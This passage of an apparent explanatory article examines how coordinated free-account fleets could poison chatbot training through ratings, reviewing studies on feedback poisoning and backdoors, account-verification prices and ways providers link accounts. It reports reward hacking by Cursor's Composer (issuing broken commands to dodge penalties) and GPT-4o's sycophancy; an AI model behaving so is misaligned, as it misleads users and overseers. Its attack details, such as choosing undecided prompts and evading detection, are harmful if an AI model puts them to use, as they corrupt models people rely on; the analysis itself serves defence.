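# Tracing Coordinated Free Accounts That Influence AI Training, and Removing What the Model Learned from Them

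## How chats and ratings from free accounts reach a model

The company behind an AI chatbot (the provider) stores what people type, what the model answers and how people react, and trains later versions of the model on part of this data. Many of these people have free accounts, which are easy to open and reveal little about their owners. One person or organisation (the operator) can therefore control several hundred accounts that look like separate users (a fleet) and use them all to reward the same false claim or bad habit. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to gain more influence than one user should have. It is also a form of poisoning, which means placing data in a training set to change what a model learns.

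Little published research covers that whole chain, from opening the accounts to changing the model. The path from chat to model is easier to document, partly because privacy law requires providers to describe some of it.

### One record's route

Suppose an operator wants a model to tell people that a certain herbal extract works as well as prescription blood-pressure drugs. One of the operator's accounts asks about the extract, and the model happens to give a more favorable answer than usual. The account clicks thumbs-up, which completes a feedback record. The record contains the prompt, the answer and the user's rating or reaction, which the provider keeps together as one training item.

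Providers often keep more than the rated answer. When a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and de-links it from the user's ID before using it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*

Companies then filter the data. Meta removes duplicates and low-quality content from its datasets and de-identifies some of the data. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers also read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were low quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who happened to read the herbal-extract chat might well catch it. Removing duplicates would catch a fleet of accounts that pasted the same prompt three hundred times,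 but probably not one that reworded it each time.

If the record is kept, a later training run uses it. The run starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from one point in training. It processes records in batches, adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, and ends by saving a new checkpoint. No part of the new checkpoint corresponds to the herbal-extract record alone, because whatever the model learned from it is stored in the same weights as everything else.

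### What the providers' terms allow

The broadest survey of this practice is *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025). They read 28 documents from six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon. Its written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon may keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models."

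Anthropic was late to start training on consumer chats by default. It trained only on the chats of users who opted in until September 25, 2025, when an opt-out policy took effect (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Providers typically exclude business customers' data unless the customer asks to share it, so chats usually reach training through consumer accounts.

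On ratings in particular, King and colleagues found less. Only Anthropic and Google explicitly listed user feedback as a source of training data. The terms have changed since, and several providers now treat a rating as a permission in its own right:

- OpenAI lets users opt out of training. If a user who has opted out then clicks a thumb, the entire conversation may go into training.
- Anthropic's consumer terms, in the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors such documents, are firmer: "Even if you opt out, we will use Materials for model training" when the user gives feedback on them. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' data by default either, but a rating from one of them again makes the chat available.
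- Google does not train on new chats once a user turns off the "Keep activity" setting, "unless you choose to send Google feedback." The company then collects the feedback together with the last 24 hours of that user's chats, uploads included.
- Meta adds people's interactions with its AI to its training data on a rolling basis, and Meta says the labels on that data can include human ratings. Its privacy policy of December 2025 counts feedback given to the AI among the data it collects, according to Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. King and colleagues found no clear way to opt out of chat training there, so there was no opt-out for a rating to override. In the EU, people can object to the use of their public data, as Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) sets out.
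- Microsoft publishes separate privacy pages for the older and the updated version of its Copilot app. For the older one, Microsoft trains on chats by default, offers an opt-out that covers past and future conversations, and leaves out anyone who is not signed in. The updated app has been available since August 18, 2026, and the privacy controls that Microsoft lists for it include no switch for model training, which does not settle whether the company trains on those chats. When it first announced training on consumer data, in Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use*, the company gave "an aggregated set of thumbs up/thumbs down selections" as an example of what its models could learn from.

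For Amazon, King and colleagues found nothing specific about ratings.

An operator has no reason to opt out, so these exceptions give a fleet no new access. They do affect which other users' chats are in the pool. Honest users who opt out remove their unrated chats, and because rating is voluntary, rated chats come only from people who choose to rate, which an operator always does. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the effect is, because the terms permit training on rated chats without disclosing how many reach a given training run or how much they count there.

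### Months or hours

The gap between a user's click and the training run gives the provider a chance to notice something odd. That gap is usually long, because most providers release a new model only every few months. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, contrasts this with Cursor, an AI code editor company that needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step. Cursor's Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it on whether users accept the suggestions. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one scores -0.25, and showing nothing scores zero, so the model gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

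In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns the users' reactions into reward signals. It then adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the training signal is noisy and is most useful when it comes from the model being trained rather than from an old batch of data.

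Nobody has reported a fleet attacking this loop, and it would not be an easy target. Cursor draws its reward signals from how users respond during real coding work, so a fleet would have to simulate plausible programming sessions, and a few hundred accounts might have little effect among billions of tokens. But the loop has produced bad habits without an attacker. When Cursor was discarding sessions in which the model issued a broken command, Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell until staff noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward. Both habits would have appeared in a great many sessions. A routine regression test would be much less likely to catch a model that recommended one herbal extract slightly too often,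 and on a five-hour cycle the model is trained on the records before anyone is likely to have looked at the accounts.

### What a single rating does to the weights

Preference tuning uses ratings to change a model's weights, making answers that users rated well more likely and answers they rated badly less likely. It happens after the model has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text and then learned from example answers. In the classic form of preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is trained to write answers that the second model scores highly.

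A thumbs-up in a chat window is a different kind of data, because there is only one answer and nothing to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for this case. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose theory of gains and losses inspired it. Training minimises this loss:

$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\lambda_y\big(1 - \sigma(s_y\,\beta\,(r_\theta - z_0))\big)\Big]$$

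$$r_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

$$z_0 = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the rated answer, $D$ the set of feedback records and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over them. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before this stage. So $r_\theta$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since then. The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's answers in general have moved from the frozen copy's. The dot stands for any answer the model might give. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it levels off. $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$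 are the weights on liked (desirable) and disliked (undesirable) answers, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies to the record. $s_y$ is $+1$ for a liked answer and $-1$ for a disliked one.

*SLIME* (2026), a paper on another tuning method, gives an equivalent short form of the formula for a single record, in which a liked answer contributes $\lambda_D(1 - \sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)))$ to the loss and a disliked one contributes $\lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))$. Take the herbal-extract record with $\lambda_D = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0$ close to zero. At the start, $r_\theta$ is 0 and the record's loss is 0.50. If training makes that answer ten times as likely, the loss falls to about 0.44, and this reduction is the only incentive the record provides. If the model changes broadly in order to raise this one answer's probability, the reference point $z_0$ also rises and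 cancels the gain, so training has to learn what distinguishes the liked answer from others.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the better-known method, needs two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It trains the model to favor that answer more strongly over the other, instead of judging a single answer against a reference point.

KTO can train a model on ratings of single answers, whereas DPO needs pairs of answers to compare. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO also beat DPO on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral when they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. These experiments used public research datasets rather than ratings from a live product, and the providers do not disclose in their terms which loss function they apply to ratings. KTO therefore illustrates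 how a rating of a single answer can influence a model, but it may not be the method the providers use.

When one kind of rating is scarce, Ethayarajh and colleagues advise giving it more weight. If there is one liked answer for every ten disliked, they would set the weight on liked answers, $\lambda_D$, between 10 and 15 and leave the weight on disliked answers, $\lambda_U$, at 1. A provider with that ratio would then give each thumbs-up, including those from the fleet, at least ten times the weight of a thumbs-down.

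Two other results work against an attacker. A record has almost no pull once its answer has moved extremely far from the reference point in either direction, so a thumbs-up for something the rest of the data has already driven out of the model goes nearly unheard. And where raters contradict each other about two answers to one prompt, the KTO update favours the majority's choice, provided $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are equal. That protects popular questions. On a question hardly anyone else asks, the fleet is the majority. (The theorem covers a single prompt with two answers, so stretching it to a product where everyone words things differently is rough.)

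### Three meanings of attribution

Suppose the next version of the model does start recommending the extract, and the provider wants to know why. "Attribution" can then mean any of three kinds of investigation. Account linking establishes that several accounts belong to one fleet, whether or not anyone knows who runs it. Operator attribution identifies the person or organisation directing the accounts. Data attribution estimates which training records caused the behaviour.

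A provider can succeed at one of these tasks without succeeding at the others. It might link three hundred accounts through a shared sign-up pattern but never learn who paid for them. It might trace the model's behaviour to a few hundred thumbs-up records but be unable to tell which accounts submitted them, because it had already removed the user IDs. It might also link a group of accounts whose ratings never changed the model. The provider does not need the operator's name to repair the model, but it would need it for a lawsuit.

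The provider can respond in four ways. It can link the fleet's accounts and delete their records, so that no later training run uses them. It can retrain without those records, starting from a checkpoint that predates the fleet. It can edit the trained model, changing its weights until it behaves as if it had never seen the records. Or, before any fleet appears, it can limit how much any single account can influence training.

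## Why a few ratings from each account can be enough, and leave little trace

A provider that trains on ratings from a great many people has some reason to feel safe from coordinated accounts. If 400 ratings out of a million come from such accounts, honest ratings outnumber them 2,499 to one, so the provider might expect them to have almost no effect on the average. Researchers have also often described preference tuning as shallow, meaning that it changes a model's tone, style and willingness to refuse but not its factual knowledge. And users only rate answers that the model wrote, not text of their own.

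Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested these beliefs with an attacker who has no more access than a free account gives. The attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes every answer. A few hundred such records were enough to make small models pick false claims over true ones. The results are less consistent than the title suggests, however, which matters when estimating what a fleet of accounts could do to a commercial chatbot.

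### Teaching a claim by clicking

A thumbs-up can only strengthen an answer that the model has already given. If an operator asks plainly about the herbal extract, the model may give the correct answer every time, which leaves the operator nothing to reward. If the prompt forces the model to praise the extract, a thumbs-up changes almost nothing, because the model was already certain to give that answer. The useful prompts fall between these extremes, where the answers vary from one attempt to the next.

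A simplified case shows how much this matters. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$, and a single adjustable number $z$ sets the balance, so that $p = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A thumbs-up on the false answer pushes $z$ upward in proportion to

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1 - p$$

The operator can give the false answer a thumbs-up only when it appears, which happens with probability $p$. The expected push per attempt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$, which peaks at $p = 1/2$. The push is less than a fifth of that peak when the false answer appears 5% of the time, and about 4% of the peak when it appears 99% of the time. A thumbs-down on the true answer works just as well, because that answer appears with probability $1-p$ and the rating moves $z$ in proportion to $p$. If likes and dislikes carry equal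 weight, an operator who rates every answer doubles the expected effect.

Hillel and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that left the model roughly undecided between a true statement and a false one. GPT-5, which they did not train, produced the false statement 43% of the time. Of the two 7-billion-parameter models in the study, Qwen 2.5 produced it in 47% of attempts and Zephyr in 68%.

Training on such a contrived prompt can also change how the model answers an ordinary question, because the same weights handle both. The more the two prompts have in common, the more an update for one tends to affect the response to the other. Consistent with this, adding the ordinary question to the end of the contrived prompt made the attack stronger.

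### Picking a false claim and volunteering one

Most of the experiments used Zephyr, trained with KTO (the method for single ratings) on 2,000 feedback records, of which 200 were poisoned. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers. No real users took part, and a script assembled the poisoned records and assigned their ratings. After training, the model had to choose between a true and a false statement in one test. In another, it answered an open question, and GPT-4o judged whether the reply contained the false claim.

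| What the attacker taught | Poisoned records | Test | False answers before | False answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 5% | 51%, or 65% with the ordinary question added |
| An invented animal exists | 5,000 of 10,000 | Open question | not given | 16% |
| Fake financial news | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | 34% | 81% |
| Fake financial news | 100 to 10,000 clean | Choice of two | 34% | 73% |
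| Code that skips a security check | 200 of 2,000 | Choice of two | not given | 53% |
| Code that skips a security check | 200 of 2,000 | Open coding task | not given | 60% |

A score of 51% on a choice between two statements is about chance. In that run, the model went from almost certainly rejecting the invented animal to showing no preference, and only the 65% run was clearly above chance. The financial result is stronger, but the untouched model already picked the fake headline a third of the time, so the most diluted run's score of 73% was a gain of 39 points. Even 100 poisoned records had a statistically significant effect. None of the runs made the model noticeably worse on a short general-knowledge benchmark, so a routine regression test would not have caught the poisoning.

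People who ask a chatbot about blood pressure don't usually offer it two statements to choose from. On open questions about the invented animals and the financial news, the attack barely worked. Hillel and colleagues tried datasets of up to 5,000 records with up to 40% of them poisoned, which means as many as 2,000 poisoned records, and the model went back to its old answers. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned records out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. The researchers assume that still more poison would close the gap. That is a guess from one run, and an operator who supplied half of a provider's feedback would hardly need to hide. (They also trained more gently for the open-ended tests, with a fifth of the learning rate and three passes over the data, so the two kinds of test are not perfectly comparable.)

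The insecure code is the exception, and probably the more worrying result. After only 200 poisoned records, the model wrote the flawed version in 60% of open-ended solutions. It could already write the request with and without the security check, so the ratings only had to make the unchecked version more likely, whereas it had to learn about the invented animal from scratch. Nobody has tested a medical claim in this way, but one about a herbal remedy may be more like the code than the animal, because the web is full of both enthusiasm and scepticism about herbal remedies for a model to have learned from.

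The training method matters too. Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal attack with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. They describe the effect as comparable, but their numbers are much lower, at 11% on the two-way choice and 5% on open questions. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests a reason. After training with 10% of the DPO pairs poisoned, two models preferred the attacker's answer on about 99% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. Yet on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with one model and 7% with the other. DPO rewards a model for ranking one answer above another, and that ranking can change while the model remains unlikely to generate either answer on its own. A fleet's success on a multiple-choice test may therefore overstate how often ordinary users would see the attacker's answer.

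### Whether the number of bad records matters, or their share

Hillel and colleagues found that the attack depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned records, not on the coordinated accounts' share of the data, as the dilution argument assumes. They attribute this to the poisoned records all pushing the weights in the same direction, while honest ratings of recipes and essays push in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the effect.

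The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. Take one pass through $N$ records in batches of size $B$, with step size $\eta$. Each record moves the weights by roughly $\eta/B$ times its own gradient, the direction in which that record alone would pull them. If $k$ poisoned records share a similar gradient $g$, their combined push is about

$$\frac{k\,\eta\,g}{B}$$

and $N$ does not appear. A larger dataset means more steps, and each poisoned record keeps its strength. What does grow with $N$ is the number of honest updates that come between and after the poisoned ones, any of which might partly undo them. The provider also chooses $\eta$ and $B$, so a count that works in a laboratory need not carry over to a company with much larger batches.

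The best evidence on how many poisoned documents an attack needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It studies backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, called the trigger. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

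Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) gave similar results. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German after a trigger. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The learning rate (the size of each training step) mattered much more than the amount of clean data. At the highest rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough, and at the lowest it took 90.

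In these experiments, the attacker wrote example answers rather than submitting ratings. The trigger also gave the attacker an advantage, because no honest document contains the trigger phrase and so none counteracts the poison. A fleet has a similar advantage only on a subject that few others rate, such as the obscure extract.

Clean data can even help this kind of attack. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, none containing a word of German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data made the copy answer in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. With only Michael's lists, the model can't tell whether the pattern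 is tied to his name or to the task. The ordinary lists have the same task without the pattern, so the model learns to associate it with his name.

The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, and in a model that took on a 19th-century persona after training on old-fashioned bird names. It needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, and in a fixed set of 30,000 it was strongest when 30% were poisoned, a far larger share than any plausible fleet would have. The effect is therefore no reason to think that a million honest ratings would strengthen a fleet's message. But it does give a provider reason not to clear suspicious records just because a small model trained on them alone shows no change.

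### Evidence on the other side

Several results favour the provider. Classic preference tuning, which uses a separate scoring model (the reward model), resists poisoned preferences better than DPO does. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the preferred answer in up to 5% of the pairs used to train the reward model and added a trigger to those prompts. On its own, this had almost no effect. With DPO, reversing 2% of the pairs was enough for the attack to succeed completely in the one model for which they mapped the full range. A fleet that controls 0.04% of the ratings therefore looks rather weak if the provider uses a reward model.

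In the same experiments, the attacker also poisoned example answers used in an earlier stage of training. Clean preference tuning appeared to remove the effect, but it came back when the attacker poisoned the preferences as well, even though neither attack worked alone. Since providers train on chats as well as ratings, one fleet's conversations might reach both stages. Poisoning both stages this way would be harder than in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, because their attacker wrote the harmful answers directly, which a chatbot user cannot do.

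Later training can also reduce the effect of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found that when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 examples targeting the unwanted behavior were enough to weaken it greatly. The provider has to know what the behavior is before it can write such examples, which is the difficulty in the herbal extract case.

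Larger models may also retain less of a planted bias after further training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied a related attack, in which automated comments on web pages praise one brand over a rival and end up in the text that models first learn from. Clean instruction training afterwards left about 40% of the bias in a model with 65 million parameters, but under 15% in models at least ten times that size. The largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, and no one knows whether the trend continues up to commercial models. An operator could also return and submit more ratings before the next training run.

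No independent group appears to have published a replication or rebuttal of *LLM Hypnosis* as of December 2026. The evidence that ratings alone can plant a claim still comes mainly from one team's simulations with small models.

### Four hundred accounts among half a million

In the herbal-extract case, an operator might run 400 accounts that each leave one rating favouring the extract. If the provider's next training run uses 1,000,000 ratings from 500,000 accounts, those 400 accounts supply 0.04% of the ratings and make up 0.08% of the accounts.

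This attack is serious by count, with twice as many poisoned records as the main experiments of Hillel and colleagues and four times the number that first had a measurable effect. But the most diluted mixture they tested had one poisoned record for every 100 clean ones. The fleet's ratings are about 25 times more diluted than that, in a dataset about 100 times larger.

Souly and colleagues came closer to this dilution, with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in 100,000, but those were backdoors in example answers. They also fitted a curve to the German-switching results,

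$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, going from 100,000 examples to 1,000,000 raises the number an attacker needs by only about two, whatever success rate the attacker wants. They caution that quite different formulas would fit the same data, and a million lies outside the range they tried. Applying the curve to ratings is a further leap. It does show how little comfort dilution offers if the count really is what matters.

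The fleet's 400 accounts each leave fewer ratings than the honest accounts, which average two each in this example, so a check for unusually active accounts would flag none of them. The provider also has little history to study, because each account only needs to sign up, ask a question or two and leave one rating.

### What it costs to be four hundred people

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the Microsoft researcher John Douceur argued that the obvious remedy, making sure that each account belongs to a different person, is practically impossible without a trusted authority to vouch for identities. He was writing about networks of computers that share work without central control. He started from the fact that two strangers can prove directly that they are not the same person only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

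That kind of proof has two weaknesses. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to solve, so an attacker with $\rho$ times that participant's resources can pass as $\rho$ people. An operator with a machine 400 times as fast as the cheapest phone among the provider's users could get the whole fleet through such a test. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, but chatbot users sign up whenever they like. An attacker can then solve puzzles one after another on the same machine and create an unlimited number of identities.

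Asking existing members to vouch for new ones does not solve the problem. If a network admits anyone whom $q$ accepted members support, an attacker with $q$ accepted identities can use them to admit as many more as it likes. If honest members check newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different false identity to each group of $q$ members, who then vouch for it. With 1,000 honest members and 10 required to vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can gain 100 false identities this way.

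Unlike Douceur's networks, a chatbot service has a central authority, the provider. The provider could demand a passport or a bank card from everyone, and Douceur's argument would then not apply. For free accounts, though, it may prefer to rely on someone else's identity check, typically a phone company's, by sending a code to a phone number. Douceur warned that a system relying on an outside check in this way is affected by whatever happens to that check.

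What has happened to phone numbers is that people sell access to them in bulk. Vendors keep banks of thousands of SIM cards and receive the codes on a customer's behalf. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices on more than 500 platforms, and its researchers published an analysis of a year of data in the journal *Science* in December 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price of one verification in the year to July 2025 was as follows:

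| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Cost of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $1,972 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $1,296 |
| United States | $0.26 | $104 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $40 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $32 |

These are averages for social and commercial platforms, and the university's announcement gives no price for an AI chatbot. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big vendor's numbers worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, largely because of the kind of SIM. Virtual numbers often carry data that identifies them as business lines, and many platforms now block them, whereas a number on a physical SIM card looks much like any customer's. But even an operator who used the worse vendor and paid for every failure would spend about $500 on 400 US accounts. Prices are high in Japan and Australia because of SIM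 costs and photo-ID requirements. The UK passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025, towards the end of the period that the prices cover.

The same vendors sell ways around other checks. They route customers' web traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from, so 400 accounts don't have to share an address that would link them. Mobile carriers often put many customers behind one address, so a provider that blocked a suspicious address could also cut off honest users.

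Similar wording is a less reliable sign of coordinated accounts than it used to be. An operator who once had to paste the same text into every account can now have a language model write 400 different questions about blood pressure, in the voices of a worried daughter, a pharmacist's assistant and a man who hates doctors. The University of Cambridge notes that researchers have found 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Running a rating fleet is easier, because its accounts don't have to persuade a human reader or keep up a persona for more than a few minutes. But the fleet's prompts must still get the model to give sometimes one answer and sometimes another, and prompts that do this tend to look odd, so a provider may catch some fleets by looking for such prompts. Hillel and colleagues did not test a filter of this kind.

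Payment details, devices or timing can still expose coordinated accounts. But the provider has to check these signals while it can connect an account to its ratings.

### Ratings without names

That connection may not last. Anthropic unlinks a rating from the user's ID before using it, and does not combine the feedback with the user's other conversations. For business customers, it also removes the link to the customer's ID. Similarly, it does not link personal details that turn up by chance in its wider training data to specific individuals.

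Keeping names out of the training data protects users' privacy. A rated chat may contain someone's medical worries or an argument with their employer, and the engineers who train the model don't need to know who wrote it. If someone steals the data, the absence of names limits the harm. But separating names from ratings protects the operator's accounts just as much as everyone else's. It makes it harder for an investigator to trace suspicious ratings to the accounts that gave them, or to find the ratings that a suspicious account gave.

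Suppose the provider discovers the fleet a month after training and has a complete list of its 400 accounts. It wants to delete their records from a dataset of 1,000,000 ratings, but the ratings carry no user IDs, so the list can't directly identify which records to delete. The provider could instead search for every liked answer that recommends the extract. If 100 honest users also liked such an answer, the search would find 500 records, and one in five of those deleted would be from an honest user. That proportion would be much higher for a more popular subject.

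The lack of IDs also hinders an investigation that starts from the suspicious ratings. The provider can't tell whether they came from 400 accounts that all opened in the same week or from 400 longstanding customers who happen to like herbal medicine. It also can't check what else those accounts did, because the feedback isn't linked to their other conversations. For an account that left one rating, those conversations might have been the best evidence, since a real customer usually has some.

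How much of this is permanent depends on details that companies do not publish. A provider might replace each user ID with a random code and keep the key in a separate, restricted system. Its engineers would see no names, but a security team could still trace a record back to an account. It might instead destroy the key, which protects users better but permanently prevents tracing through the ID. Anthropic has not disclosed which of these it does. The stored feedback includes the whole conversation, so even without the ID, a provider could match the text to the user's chat history if it still holds that history. An operator can make that harder by deleting the chats or the accounts after submitting the ratings.

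Coordinated ratings are therefore easier to find and remove before the provider removes the IDs. Until then, it can count ratings per account, compare sign-up times and drop a suspicious group in one step. Afterwards it may have only the text, which the operator controls best.

### No public case so far

No provider appears to have publicly reported that a fleet changed its model through ratings. The closest public case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. No one has reported that a fleet was involved. OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and that this was one of several changes that may have combined to cause the problem. So ratings from ordinary users can plausibly shift a commercial model in a way its maker did not want. But those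 ratings came from a very large number of people, and the update changed the model's general manner rather than teaching it one chosen claim.

Providers find and report other coordinated abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes Russian and Iranian groups that used its models to help spread propaganda. A week earlier, the company had disclosed a campaign by more than 15,000 accounts to copy the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). But propaganda leaves traces on other websites, and copying a model takes a great many requests. A fleet of accounts that submits 400 ratings and then stops leaves no such traces and makes few requests, so the lack of a reported case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

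## The case for linking the accounts and deleting their records

Social networks and review sites have hunted coordinated accounts for well over a decade. Their security teams usually start from the observation that an operator can make each of 400 accounts look like an ordinary person's, but running them all leaves similarities between them. The same operator has to obtain the accounts, connect them to the internet, finish the job in reasonable time and steer every rating towards the same goal. A provider that finds enough of these similarities can link the accounts and delete their ratings before the next training run.

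Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014) gave an economic version of this argument in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*. Attackers have a limited number of machines, which cost money to run, and their customers tend to order a fixed number of likes or followers by a fixed date. Both limits push the accounts to act together. On Facebook, a group of 450 accounts spent a week promoting diet pills with spam photos, switching among a few IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections). A random sample of 450 ordinary accounts uploaded photos at scattered times and from far more addresses. Attackers can loosen these limits by renting more connections or working more slowly, but then the attack costs more or takes longer.

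Deleting honest ratings by mistake also usually does little harm. Suppose the provider deletes 1,000 of its 1,000,000 ratings to remove the fleet's 400. It loses 600 honest ratings, or 0.06% of the honest total, and the people who left them keep their accounts and probably never notice. The provider can therefore delete ratings on weaker evidence than it would want before banning anyone. Facebook had a similar range of options, such as making suspicious accounts solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs) and cancelling a campaign's actions afterward. The loss may fall unevenly, though. If most of those 600 ratings came from patients with one rare illness, the provider would lose much of what it knew about their preferences.

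Linking the accounts and deleting their records works best before training, because deleting a record does not change a model that has already learned from it. After training, the provider can still use the list of linked accounts to identify which records it needs to retrain without or edit out of the model.

### What the accounts may have in common

Accounts that one operator opened in bulk may share a sign-up week, an unusual email domain or a supplier of phone numbers. On social networks, investigators can also compare public profiles. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a manual check for repeated usernames, shared biographies and profile pictures, and links to the same suspicious website. Chatbot accounts usually have no public profile, so investigators have less to compare. A shared payment card would be stronger evidence than any of these, since few strangers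 share one, but a free account doesn't need a card. Shared sign-up details can also have innocent causes. When a teacher asks thirty pupils to sign up during a lesson, their accounts have the same email domain and open at nearly the same time, and a parent may pay for the whole family with one card.

Shared network and device marks suggest that accounts use the same connection or machine. An IP address alone is often poor evidence. On one day at Facebook, Cao and colleagues counted fewer than 100 users on most addresses but more than 100,000 on a few. A cookie, a small file that a website stores in the user's browser, narrows the match to one browser, so the researchers suggested also comparing certain security cookies. Even a cookie match can link people who have never met, if they used the same library computer or shared tablet.

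Timing can link accounts that share no equipment. Cao and colleagues examined 1,000 of the 7,000 Instagram accounts in one campaign and found that they followed the same targets in batches, with quiet periods in between. But a television report about the herbal extract could also send thousands of unconnected people to a chatbot on the same evening. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem on Dianping, a Chinese review site where restaurants and shops gave customers discount coupons in return for favourable reviews. A sudden burst of praise there did not prove that anyone had hired fake reviewers.

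The order of a user's actions can also help distinguish fake accounts from real ones. *You Are How You Click* (Wang, Konolige and colleagues, 2013) compared accounts by their click-streams, the time-stamped sequences of things that users click on, and tested the idea with Renren, a Chinese social network, and LinkedIn. A longer version, *Clickstream User Behavior Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), used about 16,000 Renren accounts. Friend requests made up 41% of the fake accounts' clicks, while ordinary users spent 76% of theirs looking at photos. Both groups shared content and sent messages at similar rates, so a simple limit on volume would not have separated them. A rating fleet might show a similar contrast if its accounts ask one question, rate the answer and never return, though many curious people who try a chatbot once do the same.

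Similar prompts can also link accounts. An operator can vary the wording, so the provider would compare what the prompts mean or what they have the model do. In the experiments of Hillel and colleagues, some prompts had the model flip a coin and give the true statement on heads and the false one on tails. A few hundred such requests about one plant extract would look strange, but they might not on a more popular subject, because people play guessing games with chatbots, teachers write true-or-false quizzes, and a prompt that spreads on social media can reach a provider thousands of times in a day.

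### Ratings that pull in the same direction

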